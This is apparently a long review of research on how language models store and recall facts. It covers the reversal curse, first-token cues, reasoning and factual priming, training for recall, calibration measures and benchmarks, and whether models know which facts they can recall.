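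Page views are a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, which Google and OpenAI don't publish. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check this directly because they used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For rare facts, probes of the hidden states scored 84 percent, while the models answered 54 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the gap narrowed in larger models. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show how many facts the models failed to recall. It still suggests that models hold some facts they cannot recall, and these facts were certainly in the training data.

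Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, and both reversed questions for 74 percent. But when the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A model that picks "Oasis" from a list evidently has some link from the club back to the band, even if it can't produce the name unaided.

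### How much depends on the test

Much of the measured gap comes from requiring a model to pass all four questions. GPT-5 failed to do so for about 35 percent of the facts it encoded, but it failed the direct questions for only 17 percent. The lower rate applies to someone who asks a direct question, such as where Oasis first played.

The two tests also have different passing rules, which would create a gap even if every task were equally hard. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each task independently. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99 percent of the time, but all four questions only 66 percent of the time. It would appear to have stored nearly every fact but to be unable to recall a third of them. The different rules would also exaggerate the difference between popular and rare facts, because a small drop in the chance of passing each task hardly affects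 the chance of passing at least one of two but greatly reduces the chance of passing all four.

The real tasks are not independent, and some of the evidence is hard to explain in this way. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from half of the answers to 99 percent, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so the high encoding rate does not come from lucky tries. The rules also don't explain why thinking helped so much more with encoded facts. The researchers found no significant difference between formal and conversational questions, which suggests that wording matters little. However, this shows only that neither style was harder overall, and a model could still fail on different facts in each.

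The encoding tasks also help the model. The passage before the answer is typically about 100 words long, and it may narrow down the possibilities for a model that has only weakly stored the fact. The researchers tried to limit this by leaving out answers that anyone could guess from the passage.

Their choice of facts makes the 95 to 98 percent figure a poor estimate of how much of Wikipedia these models have stored. They deliberately chose facts that models were likely to encode, so that they could test small models too. All the facts came from the opening summaries of articles, had a single answer that doesn't change over time, and passed several rounds of automatic filtering. Shearer's nationality would not have qualified, because the selection skipped the opening sentences. The models may well have never stored a detail from deep inside a long article or from a website that few people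 read.

So for prominent facts and the best models of the time, the study supports Marcus's remark that models have "digested Wikipedia". It also supports the complaint that they can't reliably repeat what they have learned, though the failure rate depends heavily on how they are asked.

### Supplying the first token

A wrong first token can commit a model to a wrong answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they give the model the first token of the correct answer. For example, if a model gets the host city of the 1900 Olympics wrong, they write the first token of "Paris" and let the model continue.

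They tried this on 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion weights, using three sets of English trivia and search questions. They left out single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22 and 49 percent of each model's errors, and at least 40 percent in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4 percent of them in Llama 3.1 70B to 37 percent in the smallest Gemma, but every model got more answers right overall.

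However, a cue gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place might still guess Paris from the letter P. The gains were largest when the first token was long, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the information in the cue.

Several of the study's controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. In the Llama models the researchers checked, the most likely wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, and a neutral opening phrase made almost no difference. These results don't rule out the objection, though, because a correct hint should help more than a wrong one whether or not the model holds the fact.

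A better test compares cues by how much they reveal. If cues worked by giving the answer away, the most helpful ones would be tokens that begin only one answer in the dataset. The researchers took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices, and measured how far the cue beat the best of those choices. The cue's advantage was smaller for tokens that begin a single answer (about 8 points) than for tokens shared by two to 20 answers (10 to 16 points).

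The most careful control pairs up questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two cities. The model continues each question once from the first token of its own answer and once from the first token of its partner's, so each token is right for one question and wrong for the other. In the pairs chosen, the model had given the two tokens about the same probability. If the first token were only a hint, the model should be equally confident after either. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, where chance would give 50.

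This is clear evidence of recognition, but the effect is modest. If a model always favors the correct start when it holds the answer and otherwise favors either start at random, these results mean that it held the answer to between a fifth and a third of the questions.

Sok and colleagues also had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times. The 8B model found the right answer at least once for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. Sok and colleagues treat one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the fact is encoded, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues excluded thinking from their encoding test because a model may reach an answer by inference or an educated guess. They also found that prompting the Gemma models to reason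 mainly made their answers more varied, which would raise the chance of at least one success in 16. The results for the Llama models show that they could reach many of these answers without a cue, but are weaker evidence that they had stored them.

A model can't easily supply the cue for itself. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B start each answer with every letter and digit in turn, which produced a correct candidate for 64 percent of the questions. When they used the model's own probabilities to choose among the candidates, accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent. The model was usually more confident after the correct start than after most of the others, but less confident than after the wrong start it chose itself. The researchers conclude that choosing the right start will take evidence from outside the model, such as a search.

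### Where the measurements agree

All three studies found that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Their estimates of how often the model has the fact anyway differ, partly because one study counts rankings of answers, another counts facts, and the third counts errors. Each method can also overstate the gap between what a model holds and what it recalls, but for a different reason, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an artifact.

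Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the models. In the probe study, complete hidden knowledge lay behind only a minority of the small models' worst failures. In the Wikipedia test, the leading commercial models had stored nearly every fact, but Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion weights, one smaller and one larger than those in the probe study, had stored only 43 and 64 percent. Small models appear to lack many facts outright, and a larger share of big models' errors are failures to recall facts they have stored.

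Whether a model can't recall a fact or never stored it makes no difference to the decision to search, because the chance of a right answer from memory is equally low in both cases.

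## Why does recall fail, and how does reasoning help?

A model may correctly complete a sentence from Wikipedia but fail a plain question about the same fact. This happens partly because of how the model gets from a name to an answer, and partly because of how its training text presented the fact.

### From a name to a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise these lists in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention first adds information to a token's list from earlier tokens, never from later ones. Then a block called an MLP, which works on one token at a time, adds information using its own weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

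*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized example of recall, in which a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". An attention head, one of several units in each layer that copy information between tokens, carries "Michael" to the token "Jordan". MLPs at that token combine the two names and add facts about the person, including his sport. Another head copies the relevant information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

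This account owes a great deal to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They disabled parts of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, while the models completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that recall usually takes three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the subject. To see what the list of numbers at the end of a name contained, the researchers converted it into words partway through the calculation. For the football player Joe Montana, the top words included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.
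2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last token.
3. Attention heads use the relation to extract the answer from the enriched subject. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right word fell by up to 60 percent.

The third step involves real selection. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words at the subject.

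Geva and colleagues studied only sentences that the models completed correctly, so their work doesn't directly show why recall fails. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several kinds of attention head contribute separately to the answer, and that some misfire, extracting attributes irrelevant to the question. An error like "British" for Harry Shearer could arise if the early layers added too little information about him, or if misfiring heads outweighed the right ones.

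Later studies confirm the outline but find that a fact has no single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the numbers for the name after each layer in turn. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older work. To find which of the earlier layers mattered, they replaced some of the numbers for Merkel with those for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". They found that recalling most facts required several layers.

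For about 80 percent of the facts, the model could also produce the answer through a longer and deeper set of layers if the researchers forced it to. They don't know whether models ever do this in ordinary use. Where facts are stored also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), GPT and Llama models store facts mainly in early MLPs, while Qwen models also store many in early attention layers.

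### Facts tied to the words around them

A model can recall a fact from a name only if training has linked the two. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can memorize a person's biography perfectly without linking most of it to the person's name. They invented 100,000 people and gave each person one six-sentence biography, which stated their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in the same order. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

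The models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy, but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Larger models and more repetition didn't help, even with 682 million weights and 1,350 passes through the biographies. The models did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, and answered 33 percent of those questions correctly.

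The researchers then trained probes to read each fact from the models' hidden states at different points in the biography. A probe could identify the employer only about 1 percent of the time just after the person's name, no better than guessing, but almost every time just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned that someone with a certain birth date, university and major works for Meta. A question gives the person's name but none of these details, so the model doesn't recall the employer.

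Varying the text fixed this. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, the models answered 96.6 percent of the test questions, and probes could read nearly all the facts from the name alone. Accuracy was only 41 percent with five differently worded biographies whose sentences kept a fixed order, and 70 percent with five shuffled copies of the same sentences, so in this experiment varying the order helped more than varying the wording. Mixing questions into the original training also raised accuracy, to 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person. When only some people's biographies were varied, answers about the others improved too, which suggests that the models had learned a general way of storing facts about people.

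These models were small, and their training text was much more uniform than the web. Still, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of invented biographies, also treats varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than just memorizing sentences. A lack of varied text may explain why leading models often store facts from little-read Wikipedia articles but fail to recall them. A minor composer's birthplace may appear only in one article and its copies, while many websites describe a famous actor in different ways. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because page views don't measure how varied the descriptions are.

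### The reversal curse

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the name always came before the facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that reverse the order used in training. They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

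When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model named the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but gave the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it gave the description from the name 50 percent of the time but never produced the right name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data.

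The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name the parent 79 percent of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when they asked it to name the famous child of each parent it had correctly identified, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. This result is less clear than the GPT-3 one, because the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

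Next-token training explains much of the asymmetry. To predict the sentence about Barrington, a model must produce the film from the name, but it never has to do the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence has a valid reversal. "Shearer is an American" doesn't help with a question that asks for the name of an American, but a question about who directed a particular film has a definite answer.

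In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because so many facts are rare. They trained models on each passage both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied another remedy, in which a model sees a sentence with some words hidden and must write it out in full. After ordinary training on invented celebrities, Gemma 3 4B answered almost no reversed questions correctly. After training with hidden words, it answered 45 percent correctly. The score fell to zero when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so that the model never had to work it out from the rest of the sentence. Inside the model, a fact and its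 reversal looked no more closely related than unrelated facts. The remedy apparently teaches the model the same fact a second time, in the other direction, though the researchers' tests might have missed a more complex link.

Calderon and colleagues found that models handle reversed questions well when they can choose from a list. This is weak evidence that a model has a link from the club back to the band, because if "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and recall the Boardwalk, as it would for a direct question. Thinking may help in a similar way, because a model that writes down candidate bands can test each one in the easier direction. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

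### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps in mathematics because each step depends on the one before, but it is less obvious why it should help a model answer a question about where a band first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates.

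They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So thinking led to right answers that the models otherwise rarely or never produced, as well as making already likely answers likelier. Questions that needed several steps benefited no more than simple ones, but there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

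One explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but every extra token goes through all of them, and later tokens can use the results. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on a single try from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so switching thinking on explains only part of the benefit.

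On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No length of filler matched real thinking over many tries, but filler came surprisingly close on a single try. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on the two sets. If those figures are directly comparable, filler provided at least three-quarters of the improvement that thinking did.

The other explanation is that writing out related facts helps the model recall the answer, an effect the researchers call factual priming. They extracted the facts Gemini had written while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking off. When the model had many tries, this recovered most of the benefit of thinking, and it did much better than filler of similar length.

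For example, Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it facts about the first nine kings, but when they gave it filler instead, it named the seventh king.

These facts may work partly as hints, like the first-token cues in the previous section, except that the model generated them itself. If Gemini had already reached an answer when it wrote some of the facts, they might point to that answer without stating it, and the experiment would overstate how much related facts help a model that hasn't found the answer yet.

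### When the reminders are false

A model can also invent the facts it uses as reminders. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact extracted from the model's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of the answers were right when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

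Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would produce a gap even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still tended to do worse, but the effect was much weaker. Lines relating the success rates with and without false facts had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Some of the rates came from as few as 10 attempts, and the resulting random error can also pull a slope below 1. False facts probably do some harm, but much less than the 39-point gap on EntityQuestions suggests.

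The researchers also estimated that keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But a system would need a search engine to check the facts, and it could use that search engine to look up the answer.

### Training a model to recall

By default, models don't recall facts as well as they could, even when they think first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt for four models that already think before answering. On two sets of factual questions, the phrase raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 improved from 90.8 to 91.5 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 57.0 to 58.1 percent on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. The other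 three models got slightly worse at mathematics with the same prompt. The paper's interpretation is that developers have trained models to reason well about mathematics but not about what they remember. However, GPT-5.2's mathematics score rose by 1.2 points, which doesn't fit this explanation.

Reinforcement learning produces larger gains. The model tries each question several times, a program rewards the correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The same paper used this method to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. It rose less on other question sets, from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 4.1 percent on SimpleQA. The paper also reports much larger gains on a stricter measure that requires the exact wording of the reference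 answer, but some of those must come from learning to answer in the expected form. The model's thinking became slightly longer without looking better reasoned, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed thinking altogether. They trained three open models to answer directly, rewarding only correct answers, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training:

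| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average gain is about 27 percent of the original score. A larger Qwen model, with 72 billion weights, also improved from 34.6 to 49.6 percent on Natural Questions. On that set, training the three models in the table to reproduce correct answers helped much less, and taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped.

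Since the training contained none of the tested facts, it must have changed how the models use the knowledge they already had. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about half of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13 percent of those with none. They conclude that the weights already held some of these facts, though better guessing could account for part of the improvement. With 256 tries per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones, which suggests that training mostly made rare correct answers more common.

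The most useful training questions were those the model got wrong in all 128 samples. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83 percent of the full benefit. During the long training runs, the models occasionally got one right, and the reward made that answer more likely next time. On SimpleQA, correct answers were probably too rare for this to work.

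### Consulting the same memory twice

A model can also check an answer by thinking for longer, which doesn't require a search tool. For example, one inclined to call Shearer British might recall while thinking that he was born in Los Angeles, and correct itself. But the answer and the check both come from the same weights. If the model wrongly recalled that he was born in London, thinking would make the mistake look better supported.

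A retrieved page is a more independent check, and it helps even with facts that the model stored in a form it can't easily use. Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) found that adding the relevant training text to the prompt overcame failures such as the reversal curse, because models can use text in the prompt more flexibly than what they have learned.

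## Do models know which facts they can recall?

A model that is about to call the American actor Harry Shearer British has reason to search only if it has some sign that this answer may be wrong. Adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer may accurately reflect the model's overall record, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, for example, 80 percent should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the model uses. A model can have either without the other. Suppose that three models answer ten questions and each gets six right:

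| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| C | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which four answers are wrong. Model B always has higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so it discriminates perfectly, but it assigns 85 percent confidence to four answers that are all wrong. Model C is perfectly calibrated and discriminates to some extent.

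Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For Model B, this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so C scores better than A even though both have an ECE of zero. AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level.

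Discrimination matters more for deciding when to search. If Model B searched whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent, it would never search, but a developer who had tested it could raise the cutoff to 90 percent and catch every error. No cutoff would help Model A, which would search for everything or nothing.

### Reading a model's confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. However, this probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, and some companies don't reveal it. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model but takes many times more computation, and a consistent error, such as Gemma's usual answer of "BMW" for the maker of the Volvo B58, looks like knowledge.

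Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is in its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows each model its earlier answer and has it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (under 10 percent) to "Almost certain" (over 90 percent). But the model generates this reply like any other text, so the reply may not reflect the probabilities the model assigned when it answered. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's hidden states directly.

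Much of this research goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

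A model's predicted chance of knowing the answer also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source, so the prediction covered what the model could answer from the prompt as well as what it remembered. The difference between the predictions with and without a source is an estimate of the search gain. A model deciding whether to search has to estimate that gain before seeing the source, which is harder.

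### Stated confidence in recent models

Four years later, stated confidence is still a poor guide to which facts a model has right. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence on 750 questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave one estimate before attempting the question and another after seeing its own answer:

| Model | Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
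|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.606 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.656 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.703 |

Claude was much better calibrated, but neither model discriminated well. The margin of error on each AUROC is about 0.05, so GPT-5.4's estimate before answering was barely better than chance. Seeing the answer helped only a little with trivia. In mathematics it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.500 to 0.791, presumably because working through a problem reveals how hard it is, which naming a person or a city does not. Kale concludes that the estimate before answering, which takes less computation, is too unreliable for deciding when a system should retrieve documents.

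Kale also tested the models in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the English questions had little effect on the models' calibration. Their confidence was much less reliable on 201 questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. This seems to be because the training text rarely covered such facts, rather than because of the language.

A model's stated confidence can depend more on which model it is than on whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge the ages of authors, which is a different task from recalling facts. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12, and three other models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

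Models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers sometimes as the model's and sometimes as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60 percent when they were attributed to the model. A model that reviews its own draft is therefore likely to miss errors that it would catch in someone else's.

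Thinking improves recall, but it may not help models judge which facts they can recall. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe models' ability to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones as generally weak to moderate. They also cite a finding that long reasoning improves answers but makes self-assessment less accurate.

### Tests that penalize wrong answers

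A model can also show self-knowledge by abstaining when it can't recall a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a closed-book test of difficult facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one deducts one, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

When the test appeared, only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each answering 39 percent of questions correctly. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. This rate was 64 percent for Grok 4 and 81 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly, which gave it a net score of about −10.

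Scores have risen quickly since then. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported a score of 40 for Claude Fable 5, seven points above the previous leader, and attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. It later recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent.

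Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 9 percent. It leads because it recalls so much, but it still wrongly answered more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Some of these errors are compatible with good self-knowledge. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and a model that follows this rule will sometimes be wrong.

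The hallucination rate is a worse measure of self-knowledge than the net score, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate may therefore show only that a model is cautious. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 percent, but a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest, 8 percent.

Anthropic reports that, on closed-book questions, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. This would happen if the newer model had mostly started answering questions it had about an even chance of getting right.

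### Knowing that a question is hard

A model can have good discrimination without self-knowledge. Suppose half of a test asks for capital cities and half for the birthplaces of minor composers. Almost any model will do better on the capitals, so one that is confident about capitals and doubtful about composers will have a high AUROC. To do this, it only needs to know that language models generally do worse on questions about minor composers, which doesn't tell it which composers' birthplaces it can recall.

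Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can answer each question, without attempting it, more accurately than a shared sense of difficulty would allow. They tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging in age from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions about facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

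SQuAD, whose questions come with Wikipedia passages, was the dataset that came closest to testing plain recall. Moran and Whiting removed the passages from 1,000 of these questions and asked each model, yes or no, whether it could answer without them. They compared these judgments with the models' results.

The models largely agreed on which questions were hard. Moran and Whiting measured this by assuming that each model has an underlying level of confidence and says yes when that level passes the model's own threshold. On SQuAD, a single shared scale accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in confidence. The models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models disagreed about a question, the one that said yes was almost always the one that said yes more often in general.

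This shared scale only partly predicted performance. Across all the SQuAD questions, its correlation with a similar scale of actual difficulty was 0.59, but much of that correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Among questions on which the models were divided, the correlation fell to 0.23, so confidence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in difficulty.

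The main experiment compares models in pairs. If models know which questions they can answer, then when Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better, −1 if it always does worse, and 0 if the difference in confidence doesn't predict which model does better. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

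Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. A weak model that says it can't answer any question will seem to know its own abilities when compared with a strong model that says it can answer every question, although neither has distinguished one question from another. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect on SQuAD disappeared. They conclude that Claude's judgments of itself are as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's.

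Another set of mathematics problems, with an average τ of 0.072, seemed to be an exception, because the effect persisted between models of similar accuracy. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and based their reply on the result. This is not the ability that Moran and Whiting were looking for. In a question about a single fact, it would amount to recalling the answer and then judging it.

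In a further test, the researchers asked one or two representative models on each dataset for the same judgment 20 times. They then compared how well the model's share of yes replies and the average judgment of all the models predicted that model's success. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the group average scored 0.750. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.731 and 0.751. The group average predicted success better in every comparison but one, where the two were almost equal.

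This last result is weaker evidence than the pairwise one. Averaging many models' judgments cancels out their individual quirks, but repeating a question to one model does not, so the group could do better even if each model had some self-knowledge. People also wrote the SQuAD questions with a passage in front of them, and some of the questions are ambiguous without it. All models would rightly give those low confidence, which makes their confidence look more alike. Because the models tend to recall the same facts, there are also fewer questions on which self-knowledge could show up, and a single yes or no might miss a weak signal. The study is good evidence that individual self-knowledge makes little difference to models' reports about themselves, but it doesn't establish that they have none.

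This matters for searching because a model that knows only how hard a question is in general can't tell whether it can recall the answer itself. Suppose a model can recall the birthplaces of 50 out of 100 minor composers. If it knows only that such questions are hard, it will give itself about an even chance on each, and either search for all 100 or guess at all 100. If it knew which ones it could recall, it would search only for the other 50. A more dangerous mistake is to trust a wrong answer because the question looks easy. A model that misremembers a famous actor's nationality, for example, will have no reason to search.

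### Evidence of private knowledge

Other studies have found that outsiders predict a model about as well as it predicts itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models with at least 70 billion weights, one Qwen and one Llama, to predict which multiple-choice questions each would get right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. This could be because Qwen knew more and could spot Llama's mistakes. But when the researchers hid the answers, they still found little sign that models have private knowledge about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar for behavior in general, with other models' predictions about themselves matching a model's behavior better than its own predictions did.

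A model's hidden states contain a little information, absent from other models' states, about whether it will answer a question correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read a different model's hidden states for the same question. The study used three models with seven to nine billion weights.

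On the full sets of questions, a model's own states had little or no advantage over another model's states in predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by about 5 percent. They found no such advantage in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew in later layers, which would make sense if it came from the model trying to recall the answer.

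Choosing these questions may exaggerate the effect. If the other model's hidden states indicate that it will succeed, a probe trained on them will predict success for both models, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. But this could happen only if a model's hidden states contain information about its own success, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the private signal than on its existence.

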